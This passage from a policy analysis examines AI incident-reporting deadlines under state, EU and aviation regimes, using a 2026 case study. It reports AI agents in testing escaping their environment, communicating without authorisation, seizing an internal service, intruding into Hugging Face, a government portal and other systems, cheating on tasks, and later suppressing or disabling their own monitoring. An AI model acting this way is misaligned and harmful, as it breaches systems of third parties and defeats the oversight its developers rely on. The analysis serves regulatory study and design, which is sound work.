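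A company that reports a breach late or hides it risks more than a fine. Yahoo paid $80 million to settle a lawsuit by investors, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*. Verizon also cut the price it paid for Yahoo's business by $350 million, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Issues $35 Million Fine For Alleged Failure To Disclose Data Breach*. That cut was ten times the SEC's $35 million penalty, though some of it reflected the theft itself, which a prompt report would not have undone.

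Managers may also worry about being prosecuted themselves. MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025) reports that Sullivan's lawyers told the court the government had never before prosecuted an individual over a company's handling of a cybersecurity incident. One such conviction can influence many security chiefs. A late report can also lead to awkward telephone calls and demands for evidence, which don't show up in counts of fines.

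On the other hand, the count leaves out incidents that companies never report, which makes enforcement look more effective than it is. Suppose that European companies hide as many reportable breaches as they report, and that authorities catch none of the hidden ones. There would then be 22 fines for about 16,000 late reports and 162,000 unreported breaches. A company that reported late or not at all would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being fined.

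### Whether penalties for lateness encourage silence

Punishing late reports could teach companies not to report at all, because a late report shows the authority that the company missed the deadline, while a company that stays silent may never be caught. The American Hospital Association's *OCR announces HIPAA breach notification rule settlement* (2017) quotes Presence Health's spokesperson as saying that the company had "voluntarily reported" a breach, though HIPAA required it to report.

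Reporting an incident can lead to a penalty even when the report is not late. Order Express, a small money transmitter, told DFS about a ransomware attack in September 2022. DFS investigated and did not charge the company with reporting late. But in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $250,000 for an inadequate risk assessment and weak security policies, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026).

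The strength of the objection depends on the choice a company faces after missing its deadline. As in the earlier reporting formula, c is the cost of reporting, apart from any penalty, and q is the chance that the authority discovers an unreported incident. Let r be the chance that a late report leads to a penalty, L the size of that penalty, and S the penalty for silence.

Reporting late is cheaper than staying silent when rL + c < qS. If r is 20%, q is 10%, c is $50,000 and both penalties are $1 million, a late report costs an average of $250,000 and silence costs $100,000, so the company stays silent. If the authority cuts L to $100,000, a late report costs only $70,000 and the company files it. Raising S to $5 million instead has the same effect, because silence then costs $500,000. An authority can therefore punish lateness without encouraging silence if it punishes silence much more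 heavily.

The objection is currently weak for data breaches. With a 0.14% chance of a €475,000 fine, the expected penalty for a late report is about €670, which is trivial compared with the other costs of reporting. An AI office that checked the timing of every report would make a fine much more likely, so the objection is more serious for AI developers.

Authorities try to treat late reporters gently. In an announcement quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Takes First Enforcement Action Over Reporting of HIPAA Breach* (2017), the health department said the amount Presence Health paid balanced the importance of timely reporting against the wish not to discourage companies from reporting at all. Davis Wright Tremaine put the average HIPAA settlement in 2016 at about $2 million, four times what Presence Health paid, although those cases mostly concerned other failings. DFS said its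 penalties took account of cooperation by both Delta Dental (Willkie, 2026) and Healthplex (Willkie, 2025). But a company deciding whether to report can't be sure how much credit it will get years later.

Uber's settlement is the best evidence that hiding a breach raises the penalty. The retailer Target paid the states $18.5 million in 2017 for a breach affecting 41 million people, according to Insurance Journal (2018). That is about 45 cents per person, compared with about $2.60 for Uber. The cover-up may not explain the whole gap, because the stolen data differed and Uber had a record of earlier trouble.

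However, Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021) describes a 2021 DFS case in which a bank knew of a successful phishing attack, did not properly investigate it and told neither the customers nor DFS. Examiners found the incident during an inspection, and the bank paid $1.5 million, less than either Healthplex or Delta Dental paid after coming forward. The companies and their other violations differed, but a manager who compared the three cases would see no obvious reward for reporting late rather than not at all.

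Routine inspections like the one that caught the bank raise q, but DFS has no such routine for AI developers.

### What AI developers stand to pay

SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for a report that is a day late and one that is never filed. California's Attorney General can therefore penalize developers more for never reporting than for reporting late only by seeking much less than the maximum from those that report late. New York's original RAISE Act left more room to vary penalties, with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A 2026 amendment cut both figures by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

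The table compares these amounts with the revenue of two hypothetical developers, one with just over $500 million, the threshold for the penalties, and one with $10 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in all three states, and every violation in California) | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 0.6% | 0.03% |
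| $10 million (first violation under the original RAISE Act) | 2% | 0.1% |
| $30 million (later violations under the original RAISE Act) | 6% | 0.3% |

The larger developer takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Order Express, by contrast, paid at least 3.3% of its annual revenue, which had to be less than $7.5 million for the company to qualify for an exemption it received. The same share of $10 billion would be about $333 million.

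One incident could involve several violations, because New York also penalizes false statements and failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. A developer that missed the deadline, misled the public and ignored its framework might owe $7 million, if a court treated the second and third violations as subsequent violations. A state could also argue, as the health department did with Presence Health, that every late day is a separate violation. That would make the maximum penalty much higher, but neither California's law nor New York's expressly counts violations by the day.

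In both states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the RAISE Act bars private individuals from suing under it. Investors in a listed developer could still sue under securities law, as Yahoo's did, but they are less likely to learn about a delay when the reports are confidential.

A penalty case would make the incident public, and for a large developer the publicity could matter much more than the maximum penalty of $1 million. This makes the threat of a lawsuit a stronger deterrent than the penalty alone, but it also gives a developer that is already late another reason to stay silent. An attorney general could reduce this problem by stating in advance how the state will treat developers that file late without being asked.

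No state has publicly brought a case over a late or missing AI incident report. Only California's reporting duty is in force so far, and California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns inadequate safeguards. The first reporting case may face a federal challenge, because a presidential order directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the California and New York laws as prime targets.

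## The 2026 AI incidents measured against the deadlines

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. No American state law required OpenAI to report this, but it later published a detailed chronology. The incident is therefore the best available case for studying when a reporting deadline would start for an AI developer, and whether a report would have arrived early enough to matter.

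### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages through an internal service and reach the internet, without permission for either | An internal team sees instances of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the research network | Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, learn about the messages and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
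| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the internal service fail, late in the day | The service is down |
| 5 July | Another alert | Responders open a security incident and find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity evaluations | The leaders of the response still don't know about the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents are active inside Hugging Face's systems | Unaware |
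| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent | Unaware of any connection |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | The company thinks it may be a victim |
| 19 July | Another alert | Security staff link it to agents in an evaluation, but see no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
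| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | |

OpenAI had several chances to understand the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not yet understood what the messages and the internet access implied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

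The delay differs from the one at Twitter, where a ticket sat unread over New Year. OpenAI's staff investigated the outage on 5 July, the Sunday of a holiday weekend, and took the service offline the same day. Reading alerts faster would have helped them little, because they needed to know what colleagues had already seen.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected its model to the intrusion only after it contacted Hugging Face about material from its own investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already found the same material. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI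 would still have found the break-in on its own network, but it might have taken much longer to learn whose systems its agents had entered.

The evidence for the earliest dates is weaker than the chronology suggests because it rests almost entirely on OpenAI's word. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That window excludes late May, 27 June and 5 July, the dates that matter most for deciding when the company knew. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong forum commentary, also criticises OpenAI's account for omitting employees' reasoning, so a reader can't tell why the staff on call on 27 June thought the evaluation could continue.

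OpenAI says its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues found that breached companies often use this arrangement to keep forensic findings confidential. OpenAI did publish 37 pages, but legal privilege may still cover anything its experts wrote that goes beyond them.

### When a report would have fallen due

The table shows when a report of this incident would have been due if a law had required one within 72 hours or within 15 days. It gives both deadlines for each date on which a regulator might have argued that OpenAI knew about the incident.

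| Date of knowledge | Basis for choosing it | 72-hour report due | 15-day report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Some employees had seen agents get around their restrictions | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Responders had confirmed this and chosen not to stop the evaluation | 30 June | 12 July |
| 4 July | The outage | 7 July | 19 July |
| 5 July | Responders had found the takeover of the internal service | 8 July | 20 July |
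| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement should have prompted OpenAI to check its own agents | 19 July | 31 July |
| 19 July | The alert that led to the full investigation | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI had linked its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The calculation is hypothetical. New York's RAISE Act, which sets the 72-hour limit, does not apply until January 2027. California's 15-day limit was in force, but according to Pho, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

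The choice of start date moves the deadline by up to 55 days, compared with only 12 days for the choice between the 72-hour and 15-day limits. Those 12 days would still have mattered for some start dates. If the clock had started at the outage, a 72-hour report would have been due on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and a 15-day report on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. If it had started on 19 or 20 July, neither limit would have made a difference, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

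Each date also depends on what the law counts as the incident. If the incident is the intrusion into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had the facts before 20 July, so even HIPAA's rule, which counts what any member of the workforce knows, would not move the date back to May. To set an earlier date, a regulator would have to rely on constructive knowledge, meaning what OpenAI should have known. It could argue that a company whose agents had just taken over an internal service should have suspected them when it read about an AI agent attacking someone else. OpenAI could answer that it had rebuilt the service and that many organisations run agents capable of such an attack.

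If the incident is the agents' escape from their restrictions, the facts were in the company from late May. Using the four parts of the time to report, the two descriptions give very different results:

| | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Escape from restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the incident | 11 July | About 26 May |
| D, to the first signal someone saw | 8 days | About 0 days |
| A, to the company's understanding on 20 July | 1 day | 55 days |
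| C + R, to the announcement on 21 July | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 10 days | 56 days |

The second column treats the May activity and the July intrusion as one continuing failure. This is disputable, because OpenAI found no evidence connecting some of the agents' May contact with Hugging Face to the later intrusion. Either way, classification and disclosure took one day, and a deadline starting at awareness would have limited only that part of the timeline.

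Better monitoring would have gained more time. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitors, which read the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, so it may be optimistic.

A report on 7 July probably wouldn't have prevented anything either. On that day OpenAI could have told a state that agents in an evaluation had taken control of an internal service, that it had fixed the weakness, and that testing was about to resume. A good official might have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and might have learned of the May observations that way. But the official would have had four days to act and no power to stop the tests. Hugging Face would not have received a warning, because the report would have been confidential and nobody yet knew that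 Hugging Face was a target.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the incident

California's conclusion follows from the definition of a critical safety incident, although one of its four categories is closer than the others.

| Category | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Nothing in OpenAI's account of the intrusion into Hugging Face | A death or injury |
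| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, by a model evading its developer's control | Harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, or at least a foreseeable risk of it |
| Loss of control | Agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days | A death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Agents got around controls and used channels OpenAI didn't know about | Clear deception, and materially increased catastrophic risk |

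The intrusion falls outside the loss-of-control category only because it injured no one. If it had interrupted a service a patient depended on and the patient had been hurt, the same conduct would have been reportable, even though the agents would have been no more dangerous and OpenAI's control over them would have been the same.

A lawyer could argue for the broader reading of the catastrophic-risk category, under which any harm counts if the event could have caused harm on the required scale. The lawyer could point out that the agents had gained extensive access at a company that many AI developers rely on. However, the state would have to show that damage above $1 billion was a foreseeable result of what the agents did while looking for answers to a test.

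The deception category deserves more attention, partly because its exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour may not have applied. OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to test whether agents would deceive OpenAI, and some of the earlier activity took place in training runs rather than evaluations. It is harder to say whether the agents used "deceptive techniques". Getting past a barrier or leaving messages where nobody thinks to look is not obviously deception. An agent that gave its supervisors a false account of what it was doing would fit the term much better.

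A later disclosure may come closer to the deception category than the Hugging Face incident does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The category was written for interference with monitoring during ordinary internal work, but the behavior would be reportable only if the agents' methods were deceptive and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders can't see how OpenAI classified the behavior or whether it filed a report.

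New York and Illinois use the same definition, so they would not have received a report of the July incident either, even if their laws had been in force.

### A security incident or a safety incident

OpenAI handled the events of early July as a network security problem. Its staff opened a security incident, blocked the weakness, rebuilt the service and told the software's supplier about the flaw on 6 July, one day after finding the takeover. Security teams routinely tell suppliers about flaws, but they had no similar practice for telling anyone that agents had begun cooperating to get around their restrictions.

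The first public notice followed the same approach. OpenAI (2026) filed it under "Security" and described a "security incident during model evaluation", but also mentioned a need to improve the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). By 26 August the company had changed its emphasis, describing four patterns of misaligned behaviour, including cheating on tasks and unauthorised communication, and calling the incident a "warning shot".

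This was the kind of classification problem documented in breach law, but with higher stakes. A security team typically asks whether an outsider got in and whether customer data was exposed. On 5 July the answer to both was apparently no, so the team could reasonably close the matter once it had fixed the flaw. A safety team would ask whether a model had evaded its developer's control, which had been true for weeks. Facts that would matter under an AI reporting law can therefore remain in a closed security ticket that no lawyer has reason to read.

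OpenAI already had the AI safety response plans it had described to the Future of Life Institute, but they were not enough to avoid this. In August it said it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour, because such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety and security categories. The protocol would require escalation when agents try to get past a boundary or coordinate without authorisation, and it would settle who decides whether to pause a test or notify affected parties. OpenAI's description does not mention reports to a public authority, so the company may still have to work out who compares an incident with the legal definition, a job that nobody clearly had at Flagstar.

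### What companies disclosed without a duty

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, one day after it made the connection and sooner than any American deadline would have required. The notice was incomplete, as it did not mention what staff had seen in May or June, or the internal service takeover that responders had found on 5 July. Three days after the notice, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company intended to disclose more but gave no timeline. The early warning signs became public with the technical report, 36 days after the first notice.

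A confidential report in July would probably have left them out as well, because OpenAI could have filled in the short state form truthfully without mentioning May.

Updates during the review widened the account. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it was notifying the owners of those services directly. The review went on for months and kept finding more, as ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press chronology, records:

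- An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The government said no personal information was accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.
- OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, and said it had found no sign of a compromise. On the same day Transluce, a research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department.

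Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. About a week later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Exposure by outsiders seems to explain much of the difference in speed. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident within a day of recognising it, but by then the victim had already gone public and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. The Australian intrusion, which nobody outside the company seems to have announced at the time, took more than a month to come out. This fits the earlier model, in which a company has more reason to come forward when someone else is likely to expose the incident. But a handful of cases can't establish it, and there are innocent explanations for the delay. For example,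 OpenAI may have discovered the Australian intrusion only late in its review. The date of that discovery would settle whether Albanese's complaint was fair.

The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all involved tests run by Irregular, a security startup. Irregular said that Meta's case came from the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. The French authority's breach reports showed a similar concentration among a few processors. An AI office that received an early report from one of these developers could have asked the others whether they used the same tester. Instead, each company announced its case separately, and Irregular had no statutory duty to notify its clients or a state.

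### Whether European rules reach models in testing

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI would have treated the incident differently, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. Its five-day reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI, which has signed the code, became aware of this on 20 July, so its first report would have been due on 25 July.

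It is disputed whether the European rules applied. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the labs' tests. The argument is strongest for the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

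The Commission could reply in at least two ways. It could point out that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the test. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6, so that model was no longer simply a product in development, although the tested version ran with fewer safeguards than the one customers use. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This reply is weaker because OpenAI meant the test to stay in an isolated environment, so the Commission would have to show that a test becomes a real-world test when the agents get out.

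If the lawyers are right, the American and European rules have opposite gaps. The state laws cover models that a developer uses only internally, but they set a high threshold for harm. The European code sets a lower threshold, but it might not apply until a model is on sale. The July incident fell into both gaps, and the next one could too, because developers tend to test their most capable models before releasing them.

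By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, after the intrusion. An investigation could still decide whether a developer must report an incident that happens before release.

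### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

American officials had to ask for information they had not received under any reporting law. A coalition of states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued a subpoena in August. In announcing its investigation of OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) called the event a data breach, whereas OpenAI had called it both a security incident and a case of misalignment. If the intrusion had exposed personal data, breach law would normally have required Hugging Face, which held the data, to give notice, rather than the developer of the agents that took it.

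California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The lawsuit alleges that the company had inadequate safeguards and misled the public (California Department of Justice, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*). Boone reports that the state calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and wants a judge to order the company to change them and give up any profits from them. The reported claims do not include a late or missing report under SB 53, which is consistent with the state's view that no report was due.

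The complaint still addresses reporting. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state alleges that its subpoenas produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had been open about the incident and would continue to share information with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on either account.

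If the allegation is accurate, California still did not have a full list of incidents almost four months after OpenAI's first announcement. A mandatory report would have given the state a dated starting point in July or August, but not the full list, because SB 53 requires reports only of qualifying incidents. The Dutch inspector got more information by phoning a company once and asking for its forensic findings than California apparently got with subpoenas, though that company was not facing a lawsuit.

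The suit could also make developers less willing to volunteer information, because Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure about agents that could disable monitoring and a research report it published a month later on how capable models become harder to supervise. But the state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so disclosing less is legally risky too. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A developer that expects lawsuits over voluntary disclosures has some reason to prefer a clear duty that also binds its competitors.

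### One incident among many

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Whatever that count includes, the public has a day-by-day account of very few of them, and the Hugging Face case is unlikely to be typical. It became known because a competent victim noticed the intrusion and announced it. An incident that stayed inside a lab would have had no victim to announce it, so A might have been far longer, or the incident might never have been disclosed.

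This one case is enough to show that a company doesn't always have one obvious date of knowledge, and that an AI law with a 15-day deadline can miss the year's most serious known loss of control. It is poor evidence of how developers respond to deadlines, because OpenAI was not working under one. We can't tell from it, for instance, whether the responders of 27 June would have called a lawyer or written less down if their advice had started a 72-hour clock.

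A regulator could work out whether 55 days was an exceptional failure or an ordinary delay if it knew, for each of the other known incidents, when an employee first saw a sign of trouble and when the company recognised what it was. Those dates would help more than further detail about this incident.

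## Staged reports, second clocks and other remedies

According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Prime Minister Albanese's complaint about the delay therefore seems fair. OpenAI has apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

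Staged reporting is meant to keep organisations from delaying a report until they know more. The organisation sends a short notice while it knows little, and a fuller account later. The GDPR permits this, and the state AI laws let a developer amend its report, but none of them sets a separate deadline for each stage, unlike several newer cybersecurity laws.

### Deadlines in NIS2, DORA and CIRCIA

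The European Union adopted two of these laws in 2022, the NIS2 directive on the security of essential services and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers finance. The United States passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) the same year.

| | NIS2 | DORA | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Operators of American critical infrastructure |
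| First report | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred |
| Second report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report | Updates when substantial new information emerges |
| Final report | One month after the second report | One month after the second report | No fixed date |
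| Status | In force, through national laws | In force since 17 January 2025 | Final rule under White House review in November 2026 |

The first NIS2 report is only a warning. It must state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. An assessment of severity can wait for the 72-hour report. The authority should respond to the warning within 24 hours where possible, and give practical advice if the organisation asks for it. This advice is close to the "digital first aid kit" that Nieuwesteeg and Faure wanted, and it gives the organisation something in return for reporting early.

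NIS2 also counts an incident as significant if it is merely capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage. An AI law with that wording would have covered far more of the 2026 incidents than SB 53 did. But dividing a report into stages doesn't stop slow classification. The NIS2 clock starts when the organisation becomes aware of a *significant* incident, so an organisation that is still deciding whether an incident is significant can argue that the clock has not started.

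Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 countries that had not shown they had fully done so, so the duty began at different times in different countries.

CIRCIA has taken even longer. It also requires companies to report ransom payments within 24 hours, but no reports are due until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes its rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline and then aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and the rule was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

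Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, treats CIRCIA as a warning for AI legislators. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. Khan expects terms such as "critical safety incident" to cause similar arguments. The state AI laws avoided the delay by putting a definition in the statute, but that definition did not cover the year's best-known incident.

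### How a second clock limits classification

Of the three laws, only DORA has a backstop clock, a second deadline that runs from an earlier event. It limits filing (R) to 4 hours, and classification and filing together (C + R) to 24 hours.

The invented agent from the discussion of triggers illustrates the difference. The monitor raised its alert on day 0, the company confirmed the deception on day 4, and it classified the incident on day 11 after a seven-day review. In the table, this classification counts as classifying an incident as major under DORA. The table also includes a version in which the review takes 40 days.

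| Rule | Report due after a 7-day review | Report due after a 40-day review |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's 4-hour clock alone | Day 11 | Day 44 |
| DORA's 4-hour clock with the 24-hour backstop | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| SB 53, if "discovering" means learning what happened | Day 19 | Day 19 |
| SB 53, if "discovering" includes classification | Day 26 | Day 59 |

Without the backstop, a company with a slow review could file on day 44 and still meet the four-hour limit, even though that limit sounds far stricter than California's 15 days. The backstop makes the length of the review irrelevant, as does a trigger based on learning what happened.

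DORA's backstop is weaker in practice than in this table. If a firm does not classify an incident as major within 24 hours but does so later, DORA's detailed rules give it four hours from the later classification to report. The invented company could try to use this rule to file on day 11. If a supervisor challenged it, the company would have to defend its failure to see on day 5 that the incident was major, which is harder than saying that the review was still going on. Legislators copying the design for AI could limit the exception to cases in which the company learned an important new fact after the first deadline.

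The state AI laws would also need a second definition to add a backstop like DORA's. DORA's backstop can start early because the regulation distinguishes an "ICT-related incident" (any unplanned event that harms a firm's systems or data) from a "major" one. The state AI laws define only the critical safety incident. A backstop in SB 53 would have no earlier event to run from unless the legislature defined a broader class of incident, such as any case of a model getting past its developer's restrictions.

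The main drawback of a 24-hour limit is that firms will send notices about incidents that turn out to be minor. DORA lets a firm withdraw such a notice by reclassifying the incident as non-major, so the share of notices that firms withdraw directly measures over-reporting. A high share would suggest that 24 hours is too little time to judge severity. A very low share could mean that firms judge severity well, or that they delay classifying incidents until they are certain.

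Total volumes would be less informative, as the gap between Dutch and French breach reports shows. DORA requires the EU's financial supervisors to publish the number, nature and costs of major incidents each year, and what firms did about them. NIS2 requires national authorities to send anonymised totals to the EU's cybersecurity agency every three months. Neither requirement covers the time between awareness and classification, the figure that would matter most for AI deadlines. CIRCIA can't provide evidence on any of this until its reporting duty begins.

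### A lower tier for near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and finds near misses valuable because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events.

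An AI developer may have so few harmful incidents that an official learns almost nothing from them. Reports of those incidents also come too late to prevent the harm they describe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, therefore recommends making near misses reportable, including those that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

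The obvious objection is that an office could receive more reports than it can review. Suppose that each of ten developers has one harmful incident every two years. At the hospital study's ratio of a little over four to one, the ten would have about 20 near misses a year in total. At 300 to one, they would have 1,500, or six every working day. The Dutch data protection authority handles far more reports than that, but an AI near miss may take an engineer days to understand, unlike a misdirected letter. Nobody knows which ratio is closer for AI agents, which can repeat the same misbehaviour thousands of times in an afternoon.

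A good definition would matter more than the number of staff. Wei and Heim describe what happened when American car makers had to hand over documents about safety defects under vague rules. The companies denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the very problem it had disputed. A duty to report anything that "could have caused a catastrophe" would invite the same argument. A list of events would leave less room for it, for example:

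- a model acts on an outside organisation's systems without permission;
- a model gets past a restriction on its access to networks, credentials or other agents;
- a model disables or falsifies the monitoring of its own activity.

None of these requires estimating how bad things could have become. Developers could report repeated instances together, as Dutch organisations do with misdirected letters, and send only a monthly summary unless the danger was continuing. The office would still have to decide which reports to read closely, one of the early choices that Singer and colleagues urge California to think through.

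Whether the tier should be compulsory is less clear. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, including under NIS2. The best-known success is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected over two million reports since 1975. But when the American railway regulator copied it, only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, since these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. With so few developers, even one or two refusals would leave a large gap in the reports, which favours a compulsory tier with light penalties.

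### Limits on using reports as evidence

A company that reports an incident gives the state a dated account of its own failure. That account can be used against the company in lawsuits, which can matter more than penalties, so staying silent can be cheaper. Suppose that preparing a report costs $50,000 and that the report has a 5% chance of reaching a court and adding $10 million to what the company must pay. The expected cost of reporting is then $550,000. If silence carries a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty, its expected cost is $100,000. A rule that kept the report out of court would cut the cost of reporting to $50,000, and the company would file.

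Existing laws differ in how strongly they protect organisations that report. NIS2 provides only that notifying must not in itself increase an organisation's liability. German law lets an authority use a company's GDPR breach notification against it in fine proceedings only if the company consents. CIRCIA bars courts from admitting as evidence a report or any draft or other document that a company creates solely to prepare one.

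American aviation goes further and rewards people for reporting. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the reporting system and removes names from the reports. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date the pilot knew or should have known about it. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify. The deadline can therefore run from actual or constructive knowledge, but meeting it is only a condition for leniency, so a pilot who misses it has no new offence to hide.

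GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbor of this kind for early, candid reports about AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a sort of bond, which developers would pay at the start and get back in instalments as long as they reported in good faith, so that honest reporting would bring a visible return.

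Critics can fairly object that such protection may let a company shield its worst facts by reporting them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own October disclosure. If the law had made that material unusable, OpenAI might have weakened the case against it by disclosing it. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely both encourage learning and punish the responsible company, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each.

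A narrower rule would address much of the objection by protecting the report and the documents written for it, as CIRCIA does, but leaving the logs, messages and test results open to investigators. The state could still prove what happened from the company's ordinary records, and it could withdraw the protection if the report was late or misleading. Developers would get less reassurance, however, because a plaintiff who hears of the incident from someone else could still demand the logs.

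California already has part of the structure that Wei and Heim recommend, because Cal OES receives the reports but cannot seek penalties. But this separation would reassure a developer only if Cal OES could not give the Attorney General a report for use in court.

### Records of incidents judged not reportable

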